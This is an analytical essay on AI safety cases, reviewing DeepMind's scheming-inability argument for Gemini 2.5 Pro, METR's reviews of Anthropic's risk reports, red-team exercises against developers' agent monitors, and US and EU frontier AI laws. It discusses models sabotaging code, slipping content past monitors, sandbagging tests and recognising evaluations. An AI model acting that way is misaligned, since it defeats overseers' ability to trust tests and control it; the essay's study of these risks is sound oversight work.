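In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They considered how the model might do damage while the company was using it internally, by sabotaging code, sabotaging research or steering people towards bad decisions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out the structure of their argument, which has two premises:

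1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

It follows that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming. If *H* is the ability to cause such harm, *S* is stealth and *A* is situational awareness, the argument looks like this:

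*H* → (*S* and *A*)
not *S*, or not *A*
therefore, not *H*

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. For example, a burglar who needs both a key and an alarm code can't get in if he is missing either one. But both premises are open to dispute.

The first premise depends heavily on a comparison with employees. DeepMind argued that companies have historically supervised their staff well enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company. If a company supervises its models at least as closely, a model would need to be as stealthy as those employees to get away with sabotage. For the claim about situational awareness, DeepMind cited earlier research on how misaligned models might deceive their developers.

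The second premise depends on capability tests. Five measured stealth, including whether a model could cover up its actions, get forbidden content past a monitoring system, and influence people's decisions without their noticing. Another 11 measured situational awareness, and most of these required the model to work out that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on both.

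Since the argument needs only one of these shortfalls, the second set of tests acts as a backup for the first. Suppose each set has a 20% chance of missing an ability that the model has. If the two sets fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. But a poor harness, or a model that deliberately underperforms, could make both sets fail at once. In the worst case, the second set adds nothing and the chance that both are wrong is still 20%.

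DeepMind listed poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance among the defeaters of its own argument. It also acknowledged that models work faster than people, that they might write code too advanced for a human reviewer to follow, and that a company might supervise them less to save money. Any of these last three could let a model do damage with less stealth than the first premise requires.

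Another of DeepMind's defeaters is that its tests might be too hard. In an inability argument, an overly hard test favours the developer, because a model could fail a difficult test of stealth and still be stealthy enough to cause harm in an easier setting.

The results also varied from test to test. When DeepMind tested whether models could influence people's decisions, the models did so undetected 35% to 56% of the time. Whether a model "lacks stealth" therefore depends on which tests count and how low the score must be. DeepMind chose the tests and set the thresholds, which it called "somewhat arbitrary", and its comparisons with humans involved only a few people. The outside reviewers found only weak support for the claim that the model would lack these abilities in actual use.

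DeepMind expected its case to cover only the model's immediate successors and to last about four months. That caution was sensible, because by late 2026 Claude Mythos 5.2 almost always considered the possibility that it was being tested when AISI examined its alignment. Noticing a test is only one part of situational awareness, but a developer who reused DeepMind's argument for such a model would have to rely almost entirely on the model's lack of stealth.

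### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

If a reviewer read DeepMind's case and was still unsure whether the model was safe, the burden of proof would determine which side loses. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden.

In an example with invented numbers, developers want to release 100 models. The evidence clearly shows that 60 are safe and 10 are dangerous, and the developers withdraw those 10. The evidence for the other 30 is inconclusive. Three of them are dangerous, but nobody knows which.

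If models are released unless someone proves them dangerous, the public gets all 30, including the 3 dangerous ones. Requiring developers to prove a model safe before release blocks all 30, which means holding back nine safe models for every dangerous one. That requirement is worth having if releasing a dangerous model does, on average, more than nine times as much harm as holding back a safe one. This is easy to believe if the danger is a pandemic, and much harder if it is a temporary rise in online fraud.

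*Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay in favour of the second rule, relies partly on this imbalance. It argues that the worst outcomes would be permanent, while a delay would only postpone the benefits of safe AI by some years. It adds that tests may miss many dangers, and that developers should produce the evidence because they have more money, expertise and access than outside evaluators.

The standard of proof affects how many models count as inconclusive. A regulator who demanded stronger evidence might move 20 of the 60 clearly safe models into the inconclusive group. The second rule would then hold back 47 safe models to stop the same 3 dangerous ones. A regulator who accepted any plausible report would release all 30 of the original inconclusive models, even if the law placed the burden on developers. A law that sets the burden of proof but not the standard leaves much of the decision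 to whoever applies it.

Suppose instead that the reviewer can't tell strong evidence from weak, and the developers of all 90 remaining models submit polished safety cases.

| Rule | Reviewer | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release by default | Skilled | 3 | 0 |
| Hold back by default | Skilled | 0 | 27 |
| Hold back by default | Accepts every polished case | 3 | 0 |
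| Hold back by default | Rejects every case | 0 | 87 |
| Hold back by default | Approves half at random | 1.5 on average | 43.5 on average |

If the reviewer is trusting, requiring developers to prove that a model is safe has exactly the same result as releasing models by default. A suspicious reviewer stops every model, and one who guesses approves more unsafe models and blocks more safe ones than a skilled reviewer would.

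Putting the burden of proof on developers may also change what they do, an advantage the table leaves out. If a model can be released while its safety is uncertain, a developer with doubts about it has a reason not to investigate them. Keeping such models off the market gives developers a reason to run better tests, which might move some of the 27 safe models out of the inconclusive group. The burden also lets even a poor reviewer turn away a developer that has done no tests.

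### Why ask for an argument as well as the evidence?

If a regulator puts the burden of proof on developers, Buhl and colleagues think a written argument is more useful than test results alone because it makes assumptions explicit. For example, a critic of DeepMind's case can accept that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the stealth tests but reject the assumption that it would need the stealth skills of top humans to cause harm. The critic would find it harder to identify that assumption from the scores alone.

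An explicit argument also makes it easier to see what follows when the evidence changes. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety*, an AISI article by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, gives the example of someone posting a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) on social media. The developer's incident team could check the safety case to see whether it had allowed for this and whether the remaining safeguards were enough.

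A regulator could begin by collecting safety cases, without any power to block a release, to learn what good practice looks like. Buhl and colleagues suggest that it could later turn the best practices into fixed rules for less advanced models. Frontier developers would still have to write safety cases, while developers of less advanced models could follow rules that others had already tried.

They also acknowledge several drawbacks. Safety cases can be long, technical and partly secret, so the public may not be able to tell whether the regulator is doing its job. Two reviewers may reach different conclusions about the same case, and a regulator may accept a weak one. Regulators may also build up less expertise if they no longer have to specify what developers should do. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for years, and practitioners mostly think they work,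 but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence for or against this.

Their solution is to have capable reviewers who can access the models and reproduce some of the developer's capability tests. They suggest that governments may need to pay unusually high salaries to hire suitable people. They also advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust. These recommendations give little support to the idea that a regulator could shift the burden of proof to developers and manage without people who understand capability tests.

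### Does a burden of proof amount to a ban?

Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced general-purpose model is safe. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". Researchers haven't settled how to word a safety case's top claim, how to measure confidence in an argument, or how far test results apply outside the test. *Shifting the burden of proof* acknowledges that there was no concrete answer to what evidence would show safety beyond a reasonable doubt. It suggests one possible criterion, the ability to explain a model's decision-making fully or almost fully, which is a very high bar.

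No developer could comply with a law that required literal proof of safety. Such a law would amount to a ban on frontier AI, and legislators who want a ban should propose one openly. Officials might avoid this result by accepting something easier. They might approve anyone who submitted several thousand pages, which would favour companies with large compliance departments, or they might accept proof of some narrow property, such as that a chatbot never uses a particular insult, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

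But a burden of proof can require less than certainty. In many civil trials, the side with the burden only has to show that its version is more likely than not, while a criminal conviction takes much stronger evidence. A regulator could ask for modest evidence about a model with limited abilities and much more about one that can take over company networks. The objection works against a law that demands proof without setting a standard, but it is much weaker against one that sets a standard developers can meet for at least some models.

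Buhl and colleagues think a developer shouldn't deploy a sufficiently advanced system if nobody can write an adequate safety case for it. That would ban some models until the science caught up. Whether the ban would be worthwhile depends, as in the invented example, on how the harm from dangerous models compares with the loss of safe ones. It also depends on what other countries do, because a government that blocks its own developers' models can't easily keep out a downloadable foreign one like Kimi K3.

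### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, support safety cases but think AI researchers are writing them badly. Drawing on the methods of safety engineers in industries such as aerospace, they argue that most AI safety cases start too late. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, of which testing is only one step. AI developers have tended to finish a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong.

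Feakins and colleagues also find steps missing from the arguments. In one template for cyber risk, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence is sufficient. For a developer relying on The Last Ones, the missing step would connect the simulation to real networks, and much of the doubt is about that connection.

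Their third complaint is about hazards, or potential sources of harm. Safety engineers identify hazards first and then assess how likely and how severe the harm would be, but AI safety cases often concentrate on a few catastrophes from the start. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal is hazardous only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides that.

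These faults undermine one of the main reasons supporters give for using safety cases in AI, which is that other industries use them. If AI developers adopt the name without the methods, those industries' experience is weak evidence of how well AI safety cases will work. The result could be what engineers call "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

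Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative with the risk that a model helps someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The developer first traces the risk to relevant information in the training data. The data is too vast to remove all of that information, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds further safeguards. It then records the remaining risk, and a designated person decides whether to accept it. Under a principle used in British safety regulation, this person can stop adding safeguards only when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

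Some of the criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommended starting a safety case before training and updating it after release, though Feakins and colleagues note that Buhl and colleagues discussed this only briefly. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because an AI developer can't explain a model's abilities the way an engineer can usually explain why a wing bears a load. The developer can document that it removed texts about pathogens from the training data, but it has to test the model to find out whether this worked. Following the engineers' advice would give developers more kinds of evidence, but they would still need capability tests. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect that many of the quantitative methods used in other industries will work poorly for frontier AI.

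The two groups also disagree about how to keep a developer from fooling itself. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a third party could write a "risk case", which argues that the model is dangerous, and that the regulator could read it alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of these cases meant them to replace safety cases. But the problem remains that people who set out to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. For this reason, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

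### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be hard. It has also tried assigning someone to disagree with the safety case.

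According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines, a colleague looks for flaws in the finished case and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to activate a plan for pausing all affected runs.

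OpenAI was reportedly already putting the guidelines into practice internally. Starting during training addresses part of the engineers' first complaint, although the company was still developing its methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes different protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. While staff are using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely, and after release it guards against misuse and misalignment. A control argument relies on safeguards like sandboxes and monitoring, while alignment tests can provide evidence that a model is trustworthy.

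The veto puts a heavy burden of proof on the training team, because one unconvinced leader can stop a run. The standard of proof is less clear, since each leader decides how much evidence is enough. The leaders all work for OpenAI, and a veto may delay a model the company has spent a lot of money on. If they can't distinguish a strong case from a weak but well-presented one, or don't want to, they will rarely use the veto.

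## What have outside reviewers found in developers' safety arguments?

Outside reviewers have now examined developers' safety arguments for several real frontier models. Their experience gives some idea of how long these reviews take, what skills they require, and how much they depend on what the developer is willing to share.

### Reviewing DeepMind's case from outside

In April 2026 six reviewers from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Together they knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near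 the end, but otherwise they worked from published documents.

Each reviewer first read the argument alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the others wouldn't sway them. The team then checked what the case covered, whether each step followed from the last, and whether the evidence supported the argument. They also wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the safety case doesn't justify using the model.

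DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, but the reviewers found no definition of "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind meant "internal deployment" to cover DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. A coding agent that helps one research team is much less dangerous than one that can change the software on billions of phones.

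The diagram of the safety argument made a broader claim than the text. According to the diagram, the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, while the text was mostly about harm through scheming. If the model brought down a payment network by mistake, that would refute the diagram's claim but not the text's.

It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a deployment or had published it as research. The reviewers judged it as the basis for a deployment decision, which is a harsh standard for a research paper. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and said its gaps reflected the state of the field.

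### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers found two counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that ordinary supervision stops all but the stealthiest people from doing severe harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past the usual checks without anyone having to hide it.

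These were accidents, while DeepMind's claim was about sabotage, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold. But a saboteur could submit a similar faulty update on purpose and call it a mistake afterwards, which takes little stealth. DeepMind had labelled its evidence on this point "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short passage comparing AI models with employees.

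DeepMind hadn't published a full analysis of how Gemini 2.5 Pro might cause harm, so the reviewers did their own. In one of their scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to those that customers use. The agent changes some settings along with the code, the automated tests pass, and a colleague approves the change. When traffic next rises, the new settings bring down cloud services that hospitals and airlines depend on. The agent needs coding ability but not stealth or situational awareness, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could fail all of DeepMind's tests and still cause this outage.

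The reviewers thought the scenario moderately plausible unless the company had additional safeguards. They had no way of knowing whether Google did.

### What failing a test proves

To weigh DeepMind's test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely those results would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without stealth fails the tests 95% of the time. If the tests are good at drawing out ability, a stealthy model might fail them only 10% of the time. A reviewer who started out 50% confident that the model lacked stealth should then be about 90% confident after seeing it fail:

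0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90

But if a stealthy model would fail 60% of the time, because the harness is poor or the model holds back, the same result should raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 61%. The test report could look identical in both cases, so a reviewer has to know how models behave in tests like these to choose between 10% and 60%.

The real reviewers didn't publish such numbers, because they thought the estimates would be too subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead they used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at the tasks DeepMind had set, but weak support for the claim that it would lack those abilities in use. The two reviewers who did this exercise said that it made them examine the evidence more carefully, but that the grades themselves weren't directly useful.

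A major reason for the difference was that DeepMind had mostly tested the model by itself. In practice, a company would connect it to tools, give it a memory and let it into internal systems. The reviewers drew a diagram of such a system with 11 components, including the people who supervise it, and found that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The other components could make up for abilities the model lacks. For example, an agent doesn't have to work out how the company's security is organised if an engineer has pasted the documentation into its instructions. It may also need little stealth if it can do damage through steps that each look harmless.

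In one of the counter-cases, the reviewers go further. They argue that tests of a model's behaviour alone can't provide enough assurance for a high-risk deployment when nobody can see how the model works inside. They base this on experience in other safety-critical industries. If they are right, the same limit applies equally to tests written by a regulator.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments several times with much more access. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts.

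In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) responded in May that the evidence was inadequate. Some of the evidence came from a survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

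METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because further evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR had also used its own measurements, some from unreleased tests, when it reviewed a separate Anthropic report on sabotage in March (METR 2026).

A reviewer with no test results could have found the faults in the survey but couldn't have said whether the model was dangerous. If the law had put the burden of proof on Anthropic, the reviewer wouldn't have needed to know. A regulator could have rejected the report and told the company to provide better evidence, though this would have delayed a model that METR considered safe.

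The next dispute was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. One threshold in the company's safety policy applies when its models improve twice as fast as they otherwise would have, if AI's contribution to research is plausibly a substantial part of the reason. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher.

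In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, which METR calculated as a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

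An auditor who checked the public statement for accuracy could have approved it, since 1.97 is less than 2. Anyone with the private report could have found the problem with some arithmetic, but even an expert couldn't have found it in the public version. METR's review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

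### Measuring the speed-up

METR's assessment of the speed-up is heavily redacted, and the main public evidence in it is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Judging the estimate requires deciding which analysis makes most sense, which takes knowledge of how developers train for benchmarks and what happens to scores when models approach the maximum.

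METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated that as very loose evidence. It is a poor guide to how fast the company's models improve, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run. Most, but not all, of METR's staff agreed with the main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times.

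Anthropic redacted the public report, removing estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models, and details of what might slow research down. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project and hadn't seen the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concluded from the public report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold. But the threshold depends partly on whether AI caused the speed-up, and Cotra noted that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for thinking it did. She therefore had to rely on her colleagues' judgment on that point.

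According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic could keep the details from competitors and still show them to a government that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

Secrecy has been less of a problem on other subjects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from a few noted exceptions. Evidence about whether an agent might misbehave is probably less useful to a competitor than evidence about how to improve models faster.

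METR also couldn't insist on answering every question it had planned to answer. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and capabilities work.

### Reusing a safety case

A company that builds a frontier model into its own product might hope to reuse the developer's safety case instead of assessing the model for itself. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried this in August with DeepMind's safety case. The customer in their exercise was RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software. The researchers played the roles themselves.

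The researchers couldn't use the safety case as it stood, because DeepMind's claims about supervision didn't establish how well RobotCorp, a robotics company, would supervise a coding agent. They withdrew that part and developed a separate argument about how RobotCorp would oversee the code. This raised problems of timing, because RobotCorp might take too long to respond after detecting bad behaviour, or the agent might become more capable while the case was still in force. Faulty code might also already be in robots the company had sold, and switching off the agent wouldn't fix them.

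Barrett and colleagues concluded that customers would benefit from safety cases written for reuse, but that frontier developers don't currently provide them. Their exercise with an imaginary company, RobotCorp, suggests that the reusable part would be the claims about the model itself, though it can't establish how much work such cases would save. DeepMind's claims about its model rest on capability tests, so RobotCorp would inherit any flaws in those tests.

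They worried most that the person who approves a deployment may not understand the safety case. This is more likely when companies are in a hurry and AI writes documents that read well even if nobody has thought them through. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, an official might have to predict which claims would fail if the developer gave the model a long-term memory. The researchers have devised such tests but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

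### Which faults took an expert to find?

| Fault | What a reviewer needed to find it |
|---|---|
| "Severe harm" had no definition | Careful reading |
| Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as "no" | The survey responses |
| "Less than a factor of 2" could mean 1.97 | The private report and some arithmetic |
| Severe harm may not require stealth | Knowledge of past software failures |
| The tests left out tools and memory | Knowledge of how companies use AI agents |
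| Low scores may reflect poor elicitation | Experience of testing frontier models |

A lawyer with the right documents could have found the first three faults, and a software engineer could have found the fourth, which is encouraging for a regulator with few AI specialists. But the last two faults determine whether the test results mean anything, and they are the hardest to find for someone who hasn't worked with frontier models. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case noticed on their first reading that those among them with more experience of AI, AI evaluations and safety assurance found problems more readily. This is only an impression from a small team, but it fits the pattern in the table.

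Some faults don't appear in the documents. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes two exercises in which evaluators attacked the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. Another spent three weeks at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, and they also found a number of vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, though METR hasn't verified this. A control argument depends on such monitoring, and someone who only read a description of it would probably have missed these vulnerabilities.

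Finding other hidden faults requires access but not much expertise. In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for some of its traffic for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025 to April 2026. An auditor who knew no biology and had never tested a model could have found it by checking the logs for conversations where the filters hadn't run.

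### What a review costs

Reviewing DeepMind's case took about four person-months, and METR's assessment of Anthropic's speed-up took about six. The attacks on Anthropic's monitoring systems took only three person-weeks, and those on OpenAI's took six.

Suppose a regulator receives safety cases for 20 models a year, each with four arguments about different dangers, and spends four person-months on each argument. That comes to 320 person-months, or about 27 full-time reviewers. Most governments could afford that, but they might struggle to find 27 people with the right experience.

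The regulator could save some of this effort by refusing to fill gaps in the developer's case. The reviewers of DeepMind's case spent much of their time doing this, including supplying the missing risk analysis. They said that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. But their four months covered only one round of review, and a developer that resubmits its case needs another.

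Finding enough time before a release may be harder. DeepMind expected its case to last about four months, but the outside review appeared nearly a year after the case did. Six people working full time could do four person-months of work in about three weeks, if they could divide it neatly. Three weeks is still longer than the ten business days METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR ran a few of its own tests in that time, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it knew about earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

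A faster review usually relies more on the developer. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". The published version of that section in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more than 60 pages long and lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Reviewers who have only the report can ask whether Anthropic allowed for this, but they can't run a new test to find out.

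### What did the reviewers miss?

There is little evidence so far, and most of it comes from developers that chose to cooperate. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Outsiders could review DeepMind's case only because the company had published it. Developers with weaker arguments have less reason to publish them or invite METR in, so the typical safety argument may be worse than the ones reviewed. The reviewers also overlap, since Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both the review of DeepMind's case and the RobotCorp exercise.

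METR has disclosed its own conflicts of interest. During its work on Anthropic's speed-up, one team member discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Nobody knows how many faults the reviewers overlooked. One way to estimate this is to have two teams review the same case separately and compare their lists. If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is:

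20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different faults between them and, judging by how many were found by more than one team, have probably missed about five. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The method underestimates the total if some faults are hard for every team to find, as a well-hidden weakness in a capability test may be.

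A regulator could also test reviewers by planting faults in a safety argument. It could ask a developer to run a cyber test with too small a token budget, write up the low score as evidence that the model is harmless, and send the result and full logs to several teams of reviewers. If most of the teams accepted the score, the regulator would know not to rely on them to judge a real safety argument.

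## Who judges the tests under current laws and proposals?

The main frontier AI laws in the United States and Europe let developers choose most of their own tests. The laws differ over who outside the company must judge the results and whether that person can stop a release. Three proposals in the US Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would give outsiders a much larger role in judging results and stopping releases. Six companies have also made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026.

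| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Developers covered | Who chooses the tests | Who judges the results | Who can stop a release, apart from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Much as in California | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
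| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed | Frontier developers | Developer | Developer, with a yearly outside audit | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developer, but the AI Office can run its own | AI Office | European Commission |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Still open | Outside auditors | Nobody, by law |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Set by compute and spending in the July version | Developer and private verifiers | Private verifiers | Commerce Secretary |
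| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Developers of advanced models | Private verifiers, under federal rules | Private verifiers, then a federal regulator | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Government | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary |

### California asks for documents

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessment and the role outside evaluators played. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and send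 the office regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

The state sets no tasks or pass mark, and no official has to approve the framework. If a developer breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties.

A developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer reports that its model can't take over a company network after testing it with too small a token budget, the statement may well be false. Whether it was reasonable depends on what competent testers knew about token budgets at the time. The Attorney General's lawyers would need an expert witness to explain that,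 and the developer would bring its own.

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly outside audits, and let the Attorney General ask a court to intervene. The state would have had a harder judgement to make than under SB 53, because officials could have challenged a release if they disagreed with the developer about what its test results meant. SB 53 lets them sue a developer for misdescribing the results or breaking its own rules, but not for releasing a model that is too dangerous.

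Singer and colleagues point out in their November report for the Carnegie Endowment that California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports to review first. They also think the state needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least one person who knows the subject well. Two other contributors have since joined developers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI.

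### New York, Illinois and the search for auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires much the same documents as California's SB 53, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the act close to SB 53, and it does not require developers to hire an outside auditor.

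Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to get an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the bill. The auditor is an outsider, but the company being audited writes its own framework.

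Other states are trying to work out who should qualify as an auditor. California's SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check a developer's safety work. AB 1405 creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which its legislators may consider in early 2027.

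If California's working groups focus on independence and record-keeping, an accounting firm could qualify easily, while a small evaluator that knows how to get the best performance out of a model might struggle with the paperwork.

A Massachusetts proposal would require an independent evaluation every four months. That interval is sensible, because DeepMind expected its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to last about that long. But the outside review of that safety case took about four person-months, so repeating such reviews every four months would require one full-time person for each safety case for each model.

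### Europe's regulator can run its own tests

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using protocols and tools that reflect "the state of the art". The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code agree to identify severe risks, run suitable evaluations, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

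Developers that sign the Code also agree to bring in independent evaluators. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the developer looked for qualified evaluators but couldn't find any. The second exception is realistic because few organisations can do the work, but it means outside checking could lapse when many developers want to release models at once.

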